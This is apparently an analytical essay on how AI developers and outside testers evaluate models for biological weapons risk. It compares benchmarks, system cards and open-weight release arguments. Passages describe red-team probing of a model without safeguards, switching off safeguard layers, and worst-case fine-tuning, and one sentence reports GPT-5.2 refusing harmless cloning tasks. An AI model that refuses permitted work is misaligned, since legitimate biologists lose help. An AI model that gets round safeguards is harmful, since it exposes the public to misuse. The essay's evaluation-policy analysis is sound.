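As of June 2025, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published nothing on whether they had tested their models for biological risk. In a draft policy, xAI had listed four tests that it had "examined utilizing", but it did not report using them. Its later report on Grok 4.5 was more open and included LAB-Bench results, though by then the multiple-choice questions had lost most of their value for ruling out dangerous capabilities.

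### What developers test now

Once safeguards against helping beginners were in place, developers turned to the next threshold, which for Anthropic in 2025 was a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic tried to rule this out with another test of ordinary biology, in which the model had to process raw DNA and RNA data from published studies and answer questions about the results. It reasoned that a model unable to speed up experts at such basic work was unlikely to be dangerous at this higher level. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2%, against 62.3% for biologists with relevant PhDs, so the test could no longer rule out the risk. The same had happened with ProtocolQA, but more slowly. Anthropic concluded that the model didn't cross the threshold, but wrote that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult".

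By mid-2026, Anthropic no longer listed LAB-Bench among its biological risk tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, published on 30 June, uses two new thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds produce known chemical or biological weapons. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of these kinds. For CB-1, Anthropic ran three automated tests about viruses and screening DNA orders. For CB-2, it used two design and prediction tasks from the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics.

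One of Dyno's tasks shows how far testing has moved from SeqQA. The model gets a set of RNA sequences (RNA is a close chemical relative of DNA), each with a score from an undisclosed measurement. It has to work out what makes a sequence score high, predict the scores of other sequences, and design new ones that would score higher. It can write and run its own software. None of the sequences are public, so a model can't have memorised them. Dyno had also given the task to 57 people from the top of the American job market in this field. Claude Sonnet 5 scored above the 90th percentile of this group at prediction, but below the 75th at design.

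The other task is to predict which altered versions of a harmless virus, used to carry gene therapies, will assemble properly. Claude Sonnet 5 did better by reasoning alone than a standard specialised protein-analysis program. It did worse when it had to train its own program on public data, some of which came from a different type of the virus. Anthropic took this as a sign that the model doesn't yet use good scientific judgement when the data may be misleading, a weakness that a multiple-choice question could hardly have revealed.

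These tasks still measure skill at harmless biology, which Anthropic calls "necessary but not sufficient" for dangerous biology. The reasoning is the same as for LAB-Bench, but the tasks are harder and the human competitors are stronger. Anthropic has, however, reduced the consequences of a high score. Its 2026 report replaces the thresholds in its 2025 reports with "benchmarks of notable capability". Anthropic already applies the CB-1 safeguards to its recent models, so another high score on a CB-1 test doesn't trigger anything new.

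Anthropic still tests whether its models can find errors in molecular biology protocols, with web search allowed. It once measured this skill as a possible danger, but it now reports the result in a chapter on what Claude Sonnet 5 can do for the life sciences. FutureHouse also intended to measure usefulness in 2024.

OpenAI still uses ProtocolQA as a risk test. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (30 October 2026) lists the open-ended version under biological and chemical risk, next to TroubleshootingBench. SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios have not lasted as well, and neither is on that list or among the risk tests for Claude Sonnet 5. However, xAI still included LAB-Bench questions in their original multiple-choice format for Grok 4.5.

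For its newest flagship model, OpenAI separates tests by the decision they inform. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has one group of tests for high biological capability, another for "critical" capability, which concerns help to well-resourced experts, and a third that is only informational. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, picked out several tests he had not seen before:

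- In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. Seven academics supplied 21 results that they had not yet made public.
- In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent a method for a prediction task in computational biology. OpenAI grades how well the method works and, separately, how novel it is.
- Sequitur Research had the model run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks, in which it altered the DNA of three harmless organisms, operated instruments and recovered from mistakes.

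These tests cover much of what ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios leave out, such as recovering from a mistake halfway through a project, but they are somewhat less clear than the older tests. Bio-Probe relies on 21 unpublished results, which outsiders can't inspect, and its sample is small, as was that of Cloning Scenarios. OpenAI also acknowledges that it has no threshold for the simulated laboratory, so nobody knows yet what result would be worrying.

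OpenAI also used the judgement of two leading experts in pandemic science, who tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They concluded that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is another rule-out argument, based on experts' impressions instead of a score. It could be better evidence than any benchmark, because the experts were examining something close to the ability that people fear. But it relies on two people, and outsiders can't check their conclusion because OpenAI, for good reason, kept their specific findings secret.

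SecureBio, an independent organisation, also tested the model before release. It received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of knowledge, longer tasks that the model carries out with software, refusals, and questioning by virologists. GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the median expert across the knowledge tests. Compared with GPT-6 Astra, it did slightly better on two virology tests and one about human pathogens, and worse on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and a test of highly specialised biology. SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological ability.

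The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test is the most similar in that set to ProtocolQA because it includes troubleshooting questions. The newer model scored lower on it despite improving overall. This drop matters less for safety than it would have in 2024, because both models scored so far above the experts that neither score could rule out dangerous capability.

SecureBio's most consequential finding concerned the model's refusals rather than its ability. When testers switched off a separate layer of safeguards, an early version of the model refused one hazardous task far less often than its predecessors had. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout. Once a developer accepts that a model is capable of harm, the case for release depends on safeguards, so finding a fault in one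 is more useful than measuring a benchmark score more precisely.

### The decision on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic treats its recent most capable models, Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It has been less sure about ruling out CB-2, and described that decision for Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced groups. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged that the model fell short of functionally replacing rare expert talent.

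In September 2026, outside reviewers examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1. They agreed with Anthropic that the model probably doesn't reach CB-2, but were uneasy about how the company had come to that conclusion. Anthropic relied mostly on experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgement, ideas and technical guidance. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on help with chemical weapons. Replacing one or two members of such a small group could easily have changed its conclusion.

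The reviewers also questioned the RNA design task, estimating that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of computer use and an allowance of a million tokens, worth about $50. Anthropic's own results for Claude Sonnet 5 give this objection some support. The model improved on every measure when it was given twice the tokens, a 24-hour limit and eight graded reports from an earlier model's attempts. The reports may account for most of the gain, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a larger budget. Still, a group trying to replace a rare specialist would be unlikely to stop at $50, and a rule-out test should allow for higher spending.

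Their strongest criticism was that nobody outside Anthropic appeared to have checked its chemical and biological assessment. The company had given outsiders a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine for other risks, including the model acting on its own. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks from first access to final report, so an outside check needn't delay a release by much. Outside testers could also see results that Anthropic can't safely publish. That access matters more as the decisive evidence moves from public questions to private conversations with experts.

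### Acting on what nobody can rule out

Critics of the ASL-3 decision on Claude Opus 4 can point out that Anthropic imposed safeguards without showing that the model was dangerous. Its reason was that it couldn't rule out danger, partly because its tests had become too easy. On this view, a company can restrict a useful product based on little more than a high test score. GPT-5.2's refusals of harmless cloning tasks show how much such restrictions can hinder legitimate biologists.

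The reply is that leaving out safeguards that were needed would do far more harm than adding ones that weren't. Suppose a biological catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as a year of inconvenience for users. Safeguards would then be worth having if they lowered the chance of catastrophe that year by more than 1 in 10,000. A developer doesn't need strong evidence to believe they would, so evidence too weak to show that a model is dangerous may still justify a precaution.

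Without some limit, that calculation would have justified the same safeguards on GPT-4o. Developers need some reason to think that a model adds danger beyond what is already available, and a high score on ProtocolQA is a poor one. Anthropic had better reasons with Claude Opus 4. Deloitte's specialists found that the risk had grown in particular areas, and the model had crossed the upper threshold on one of the two virology tasks. Ho and Berg, who are sceptical of most of the tests involved, concluded that Anthropic was "largely justified". That seems right, and the LAB-Bench scores were not needed to justify the decision.

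Safeguards adopted because tests couldn't rule out a risk are also hard to withdraw. Anthropic called its decision provisional in May 2025. More than a year later, it still found it difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the equivalent threshold, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5 the safeguards because it had given them to less capable models. As rule-out tests saturate, developers can't rule out the risk for any capable model, and the safeguards become the normal condition of release. That may be a good policy, but it no longer depends much on the test results. It also puts the burden on developers that test thoroughly, since a developer that runs no tests never has to report that it couldn't rule something out.

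Uncertain results led Anthropic to add safeguards at the lower threshold but not at the higher one. In 2025 its doubts about Claude Opus 4 were enough for it to introduce ASL-3 safeguards. Later that year it described the case for ruling out the next threshold as "less clear for Claude Opus 4.5 than we would like", but released the model without the next level of safeguards. It also released Mythos 5 without them, on a judgement that it called much less clear than before. There is a reasonable defence of these releases, because replacing a world-class specialist is a far higher bar than helping a beginner. Experts who tried the models also found specific weaknesses, though a mistake at the higher threshold could be worse.

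## Open-weight models: comparing a release with what is already available

When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused too few hazardous requests, OpenAI replaced it before launch. It could have done the same after launch, because the model runs on OpenAI's own servers. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, so after release its developer can't recall the copies, see what people ask them, or stop users from removing the safeguards.

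Developers adjust the safeguards of hosted models after release. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests whether models refuse dangerous biology questions and answer harmless ones. During the three months in which SecureBio finished the work, Google added a layer of refusals to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals of dangerous questions rose by almost 30%, and it answered as many harmless ones as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became more permissive over the same period. A downloaded model stays as released unless its user changes it.

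Test results matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. If a hosted model gets worrying results, the developer can add safeguards and release it anyway, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. With an open-weight model, the developer mostly has to choose between releasing it and not releasing it, and a release can't be undone. The results also have to remain reassuring if users give the model better DNA software or train it further.

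Showing that a capable model is harmless has become very difficult. For one of its open-weight models, Meta made the more modest argument that people could already download others at least as capable.

### Meta's case for releasing Code World Model

Code World Model (CWM) is a model for writing and reasoning about computer code. It isn't meant for biology, but Meta tested it for chemical and biological risk before release. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* sorts the tests by the skill they measure and by how closely they approach dangerous work:

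| | Public | Private, dual-use | Private, high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | LitQA2, WMDP | Virology Capabilities Test, Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | BioKnowledge Proxy, Human Pathogens Capabilities Test |
| Experimental design | ProtocolQA, SeqQA, BioLP-Bench | – | BioProtocol Proxy |

The three LAB-Bench sets, ProtocolQA, SeqQA and LitQA2, are in the public tier, the furthest from dangerous work. Meta left out Cloning Scenarios. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could also be used to cause harm. Meta commissioned the high-risk tier's two Proxy tests, which use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms. For the BioProtocol Proxy, specialists wrote 60 full-length protocols for 15 stand-ins, and Meta's team turned them into 400 questions about step order and missing steps.

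Meta gave the same tests to three open-weight models from 2025: Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, its own Llama 4 Maverick and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (biology) | 78.1 | 83.2 | 86.4 | 86.3 | – |
| BioLP-Bench | 17.7 | 12.5 | 15.9 | 25.0 | – |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.7 | 38.5 | 41.8 | 47.4 | 33.0 |
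| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 23.8 | 25.7 | 27.3 | 40.7 | 22.0 |
| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | 31.2 | 33.2 | 39.4 | 48.1 | 31.0 |
| BioProtocol Proxy | 43.6 | 51.0 | 46.0 | 50.3 | – |

Meta gives exact scores for all four models on nine chemical and biological tests. CWM came last on eight and second on BioLP-Bench. On LAB-Bench, Meta found that CWM performed at or below the level of similarly capable open models. Meta concluded that CWM poses no risks "beyond those present in the current AI ecosystem", rated the risk "moderate" under its own safety policy, and released the model.

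This is fairly convincing as a comparison. Many of the gaps between CWM and the next model up are within the margin of error, but nearly all are in the same direction. Meta was right to compare CWM with the best available model on each test, since a person looking for help can choose the best one for the task. The ProtocolQA result adds little, because Meta used 82 questions where the public set has 108. CWM scored 53.1%, with a margin of error of about 11 points either way. All four models answered the same questions, so the smaller set affects their ranking less than it affects comparisons between CWM and models that other developers tested.

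The report is dated 11 May 2026, but Meta's team last consulted its web sources in September 2025, so the tests are probably months older than the report. The out-of-date comparison group, normally a serious weakness, makes the test stricter here, because people can still download the 2025 models and any better ones released since then would only reduce CWM's contribution.

On all three tests with an expert score (last column of the table), CWM did about as well as the experts, and the other three models did better. Two of these tests are about viruses and dangerous human pathogens. A rule-out test is reassuring only if a model clearly fails it, and none of the four did. These scores would have been a reason for concern if CWM had been the first open-weight model to reach them, so Meta's case for releasing it depends almost entirely on the other three models already being available.

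An open-weight release can add risk even if it only equals the scores of models that are already available. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, so CWM needs far less memory and more people can run it on their own machines. Benchmark scores don't reflect this difference in access. It probably matters little for CWM, which is weak at biology for its time, but a small model that matched the best open ones would widen access without setting a new high score.

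### Testing a model that someone has retrained

Meta tested CWM as released, without fine-tuning it (training it further on selected material), because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It said it intended to explore tests with fine-tuning in future.

Meta's assumption would be reasonable for a hosted model. With an open-weight model, one skilled person can retrain a copy and post it online, and everyone else can download the result. The assumption therefore has to hold for every skilled person with access to the weights.

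*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (August 2025) reports OpenAI's tests on versions of gpt-oss-120b that it had trained to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to find out what an attacker might achieve. An internal safety group reviewed the results and concluded that even with OpenAI's own advanced training methods, the model did not reach the "high" level of biological capability.

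OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. On most of the tests, at least one existing open model nearly matched the retrained gpt-oss-120b. The comparison probably overstated the difference, because OpenAI had retrained its own model but tested the existing ones as they were, and an attacker could retrain those too.

OpenAI therefore had two independent arguments for release: the model stayed below a fixed limit, and it added little to what was already available. If the second argument had failed, the first would still have given some support, whereas Meta relied mainly on comparing its model with what was available.

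METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether retraining could produce high capability. It explicitly did not evaluate the merits of releasing the weights. An external review like this can make the measurement more trustworthy, but someone still has to decide how much added risk is acceptable.

### How the accepted level can rise

Suppose the best open-weight model scores 50% on ProtocolQA. A developer releases one that scores 55% and correctly reports that the difference is not statistically significant, since the margin of error on such a gap can be about 13 points. The next developer releases a model that scores 60%, after comparing it with the 55% model. After six such releases, the best open-weight model scores 80%, about expert level, although each developer found no significant increase and none decided that an open-weight model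 at expert level was acceptable.

OpenAI justified releasing gpt-oss-120b partly by pointing to the open models already available. Meta then used gpt-oss-120b as one of three models to compare with its own model, CWM, and gpt-oss-120b had the highest score on six of the nine tests. Without it in the comparison, CWM would have had the top score on BioLP-Bench but would still have come last on the other eight tests. So gpt-oss-120b raised the level against which Meta judged CWM, but it did not decide the outcome.

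A strict version of the rule doesn't have this problem, because if every developer released only models no better than the best one available, the baseline would never rise. It rises because tests are imprecise, because developers rule out only "significant" increases, and because some developers don't follow the rule. A single company that releases a much stronger model raises the baseline for everyone else, including careful developers.

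The strongest argument for comparing a release with available models is that the comparison shows what the release would change. If a malicious person can already download a better model, withholding a weaker one protects nobody, and it deprives researchers and small companies of a model they can inspect, adapt and run without sending their data to anyone. Under an absolute limit, a developer might have to withhold a model that adds no danger. This argument for comparison seems good enough for CWM, a coding model that did worse in biology than the models it was compared with.

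The argument that a release adds little to what is already available is much weaker for a model at the front of the field, where even a small increase is new. Comparing each release with the latest models also can't show how far the level of risk has risen over several years. To measure that, developers would need to keep an older reference point as well, such as the open models available on a fixed date or what people can do with the internet alone, and could report the increase over both. Someone might still accept the higher risk because of the benefits of open models, but others could then see and dispute that decision.

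How strict a release standard is also depends on which models the release is compared with. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot, discussing its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, said it aims not to release weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". If that frontier includes closed models, this standard is looser than Meta's, because an open model could match the best closed one without the monitoring and account bans that a company can impose on its own service.

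Moonshot also removed cyber-related material from the model's training while keeping general coding skills. Unlike a refusal, a gap in the model's knowledge remains after the model is downloaded, though a skilled user could try to fill it with further training. A biology equivalent would leave out hazardous material and keep ordinary laboratory knowledge. ProtocolQA and SeqQA would be almost useless for checking whether this had worked, because they test the knowledge the developer would want to keep.

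### Concordia AI's monitoring of ability and safeguards

Outsiders can also track the general level of available models. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, started its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform in 2025 to compare models from 15 developers in China, the United States and elsewhere. The platform's first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered risks from cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control over AI.

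The platform's tests of ability in biology include SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios and BioLP-Bench. In the first report, four models scored higher than the experts on BioLP-Bench, and two did so on Cloning Scenarios. On SeqQA, the best model, GPT-5, scored 71.5%, compared with 79% for experts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already scored higher with DNA software, so these figures can understate what a well-equipped user could do.

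Concordia AI measures safeguards separately, mostly by counting refusals of harmful requests. On SOSBench-Bio, one of its two sets of harmful biology questions, 15% of models refused more than 80% of the requests, and 35% refused less than 20%. The platform combines each model's capability and safety scores into a risk index. A very capable model with strong safeguards can therefore have a lower index than a less capable model that answers every request.

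Risk trends varied among both American and Chinese models. The American GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices in all four areas. The indices of three Chinese families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose and then fell in biology, chemistry and cyberattacks. Hunyuan, from the Chinese company Tencent, rose steeply in biology. The American model Grok rose sharply in loss of control. The highest biological index of any model was 38% higher than a year earlier.

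Combining capability and safeguards into one score makes sense for a hosted model, whose users encounter both together, but it is misleading for an open-weight model, whose safeguards can be removed. For example, a hypothetical open-weight model that scores 80 for capability and 90 for safety looks safer than one that scores 60 and 30, but it is the more dangerous of the two once someone removes its safeguards. For open-weight models, the capability score alone is the better guide to the worst case, and a high safety score mainly indicates a lower risk of casual misuse.

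In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter reported that safeguards against misuse had improved, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform three weeks earlier, so part of the rise may come from a change in how it calculates the index.

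### How far the open models of 2026 trail in biology

Government testers have published more about the hacking skills of the leading open-weight models than about their biology skills. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart CAISI, formerly US AISI, published a joint assessment of the cyber capabilities of Moonshot's Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). UK AISI also tested two other Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports that UK AISI found the best open models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

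Estimates of the general gap are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts it at four to eight months. *Five Things (June 5, 2026)* cites Epoch AI's estimate that open models had been about four months behind since January, but notes that this relies on a generous definition of catching up. The gap Epoch AI estimates is also roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 on its capability index. OpenAI released those models about eight months apart, so four months is probably near the lower end.

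In the DeepAutonomy Team's experiment with SeqQA2, access to databases and software cut the lead of GPT-5.5, a closed model, over the other three models, all open-weight, from about 30 points to less than 10. In sequence work, open models may therefore trail by much less in practice than their unaided scores suggest.

Laboratory troubleshooting is harder to compare. In April 2026, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 56.2% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and 64.7% on the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test in SecureBio's evaluation. The best open model Meta had tested, gpt-oss-120b, scored 9 and 17 points lower, respectively. But that model was eight months old by then, and Meta and SecureBio may have set up the tests differently, so the figures don't show how far the best open models of 2026 were behind. SecureBio has since opened a public dashboard with standardised scores for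 models from nine companies, which makes such comparisons more reliable.

Anthropic has applied extra biological safeguards to its strongest models since May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. If biology follows the general pattern, with open models lagging by eight months, they would have matched the abilities of those first safeguarded models by about March 2026. People can therefore probably download abilities that two leading companies considered too risky to offer without protection. The companies adopted the safeguards as a precaution, so this doesn't prove that the open models are dangerous.

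Open-weight models have weaker safeguards than closed models even before anyone tampers with them. SecureBio tested 52 models on its BioTIER questions, written by 15 specialists with PhDs. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open ones, and argues that even the strongest safeguards offer little practical security when capable and permissive open models are freely available.

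SecureBio's argument goes somewhat too far. A delay of several months gives governments and companies time to prepare, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, with around 3 trillion parameters, is too large for most people to run at home. Many users will reach it through a hosting company, which could monitor requests. The argument is also open to misuse, because a closed developer could cite the available open models as a reason to drop its own safeguards. Open-weight developers could then cite the unprotected closed model to justify their next release.

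## Comparison with tests written about hazardous biology

Much of the evidence on how well open-weight models do in biology comes from tests by SecureBio, some of which concern viruses and dangerous pathogens. Such tests have advantages over questions about routine cloning as measures of risk, but published scores suggest that most biology tests rank models in nearly the same order, whether or not they cover hazardous topics.

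### What the tests contain

WMDP, which Meta used in its tests of CWM, is the most like a school exam. Academic and professional experts wrote its questions, 1,273 in biology and 408 in chemistry. Ho and Berg describe the questions as textbook-like and often similar to a science quiz. They suggest this is because its makers wanted to support research on "unlearning", which means removing hazardous knowledge from a model.

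Each question in SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) describes a practical laboratory problem, often with an image, and the solver has to work out what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their own lab work. Other experts reviewed the questions anonymously, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer with a web search. The remaining 322 questions cover virology methods that people could misuse and closely related methods. SecureBio left out general molecular biology and a small amount of material that it considered too hazardous.

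SecureBio then wrote two tests modelled on VCT. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers techniques that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogens Capabilities Test covers practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Because SecureBio wrote both to a similar design, comparing them helps show how much a hazardous subject affects scores.

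*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can finish a piece of work using biology software. Its three tasks are designing pieces of DNA, programming a laboratory robot, and solving a dual-use design problem. A program marks the results.

| Test | Subject | Format | Written by | Expert score | Recent model score | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, for comparison | Ordinary protocols | 108 multiple-choice questions | FutureHouse | About 79% | 90.7% (Claude Opus 4.5) | Public |
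| WMDP, biology | Hazardous knowledge | 1,273 multiple-choice questions | Academic and professional experts | – | 86.4% (Llama 4 Maverick) | Public |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology | 322 questions, most with images | Virologists, for SecureBio | 22.1% | 52.0% (GPT-5.5) | Private, design published |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Everyday techniques | 200 questions | SecureBio | 33% | 56.2% (GPT-5.5) | Private |
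| Human Pathogens Capabilities Test | Work with dangerous pathogens | 100 questions | SecureBio | 31% | 64.7% (GPT-5.5) | Private |
| ABC-Bench | DNA design and lab automation | Three tasks using software | SecureBio and Active Site | 20–33%, depending on the task | 100% on two tasks (various models) | Design published |

The GPT-5.5 scores come from SecureBio's April 2026 tests of a pre-release version. The WMDP score comes from Meta's report, which gives no expert score for that test. Stronger models have come out since, so the scores probably understate what the best models can do now.

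A more dangerous subject doesn't make a test harder for models. Of the three SecureBio tests in the table that GPT-5.5 took, it did best on the one about dangerous pathogens. These tests are also less directly about danger than their names suggest. SecureBio notes that VCT "does not measure hazardousness per se", since scientists use all its methods every day for beneficial research.

On ABC-Bench, every model that attempted a task beat the median expert on it. The experts had PhDs or equivalent experience, and spent 175 hours on the tasks, about five hours per submission. The limit was five hours, so some may have run out of time. The tasks require both molecular biology and programming, and some experts lost marks through programming errors, so the comparison is weak evidence about their skill in biology alone.

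The robot task was also tested in a real laboratory. In three experiments with a standard commercial kit, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the robot's instructions, and a person passed error messages back to the model until the program ran. The DNA joined correctly all three times. Liu and colleagues note that this success rate was higher than in their simulated version of the task, probably because the model hadn't always checked its own work in the simulation.

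### Epoch AI's case for the virology test

In their analysis for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg argue that VCT is substantially more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. They give two main reasons:

- Relevance: VCT targets the tacit knowledge that practical work with viruses requires. LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge without much connection to practice.
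- Difficulty: VCT's questions are harder and less artificial than ProtocolQA's planted errors. A model that beats experts on them is therefore a more credible source of help for an amateur, although Ho and Berg remain generally sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice scores.

The argument from relevance is convincing. Inferring a risk involving viruses from a LAB-Bench score requires assuming that skill at ordinary biology carries over to virology, and VCT largely removes the need for that assumption. It doesn't help with later steps in the inference, such as judging whether a beginner could use the model's advice.

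The argument from difficulty is weaker, because the experts' 22% is partly a result of the format. In the multiple-choice version, a solver has to select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Suppose a question has five statements and an expert judges each one correctly 74% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the expert will get the whole question right only 22% of the time (0.74⁵). On the same assumptions, GPT-5.5's 52% corresponds to judging about 88% of statements correctly. GPT-5.5 is still clearly ahead, but by about 14 percentage points per statement rather than 30 per question.

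The answer key also depends on a few virologists agreeing on the right way to solve each problem. SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse than expected at identifying this consensus, while models were surprisingly good at it, perhaps because they have learned from the writing of so many specialists. It also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. Once models are better than the people who write the answers, it is hard to tell whether the model or the key is wrong.

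Still, when models appear to have overtaken experts depends heavily on the test. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, beat the median virologist on VCT. When LAB-Bench came out five months later, models were well below human level on almost all of it. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked in the 75th percentile of virologists on VCT, yet US AISI found that the same model was well below the experts on Cloning Scenarios. Anyone relying on LAB-Bench in 2024 would have been more reassured than someone with access to VCT. The tests used different experts and formats, so neither gives the true date at which models reached expert level.

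### How the tests rank models

If VCT measured an ability that other tests miss, it should sometimes put models in a different order. Meta's scores for CWM and three other open-weight models, in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, give the following rankings:

| Tests | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT (text only), molecular biology, human pathogens, both versions of the BioKnowledge Proxy | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM |
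| WMDP, biology and chemistry | Llama 4 Maverick | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder | CWM |
| BioProtocol Proxy | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | CWM |
| BioLP-Bench | gpt-oss-120b | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | CWM | gpt-oss-120b |

Five tests rank the four models in the same order. They include the molecular biology test, which covers everyday techniques, and the pathogens test, which covers dangerous organisms. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so this much agreement is unlikely to be chance. On WMDP's biology questions, only the top two models swap places, and their scores are 0.1 points apart.

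The two biology tests whose rankings differ most from the rest both involve written protocols. BioLP-Bench uses ordinary techniques and the BioProtocol Proxy uses stand-ins for dangerous organisms, so the kind of task seems to affect the rankings more than the subject's danger does. But the two tests' rankings differ from each other, and several of the gaps are within the margin of error.

General ability doesn't fully explain how models rank on these tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came first or second on every biology and chemistry test but last on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, which have the same multiple-choice format. Scores on the biology tests therefore seem to share a more specific cause, such as how much scientific text a model has learned from.

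A much larger study, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety and found similar overlap outside biology. Rankings from knowledge tests often matched rankings from reasoning tests as closely as they matched those from other knowledge tests. In a subset of the benchmarks, a shared format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. SecureBio's tests share a format, which could explain some of their agreement. It can't explain all of it, because one version of Meta's BioKnowledge Proxy uses a different format, with a single correct answer per question, and ranks the models in the same order.

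Two tests that rank models identically can still differ in which models they distinguish clearly. On WMDP's biology questions, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick both scored about 86%. On the text-only part of VCT, they scored 40.7% and 27.3%, a gap slightly larger than its margin of error of about 11 points. WMDP had become too easy to show this difference. However, WMDP is better at distinguishing CWM from gpt-oss-120b, because its 1,273 questions give a much narrower margin of error than VCT's 101 text-only questions.

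This favours Ho and Berg's argument when the models are strong. Ellison and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in their RAND study, which found that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risk. An average over a whole benchmark can hide such gains because it includes easy questions that every new model gets right.

Rankings of closely matched models are less stable, as SecureBio's mixed results for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra showed. Edison Scientific's leaderboard for LABBench2 puts GPT-5.2 just ahead of GPT-5.2 Pro, 60.9% to 58.3%. The Pro version leads 63.2% to 56.2% on SecureBio's World Class Bio, a set of 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Differences this small may come from test settings, refusals or chance, and are weak evidence of which model is more dangerous.

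SecureBio also combines its results into a single Bio Capabilities Index, which it publishes on its dashboard, using the same method as Epoch AI's general index of model ability. Such an index is most useful if scores on the different tests mostly rise and fall together, as they seem to, but it would hide a model's unusual strength in one hazardous area.

For most models, a high score on a test of general biology makes a high score on a test of hazardous biology likely. This would probably not hold for a model from which a developer had removed only the hazardous knowledge.

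### What secrecy protects and what it hides

WMDP and most of LAB-Bench are public. SecureBio's *2025 in Review* lists the molecular biology test, the pathogens test and World Class Bio as non-public, and Meta classifies VCT as private. Keeping a test private makes it much harder for developers to train on its questions, by accident or on purpose, and lets the test cover material that would be irresponsible to publish. The molecular biology test covers everyday techniques, so the main reason for its privacy is to keep the questions out of training data.

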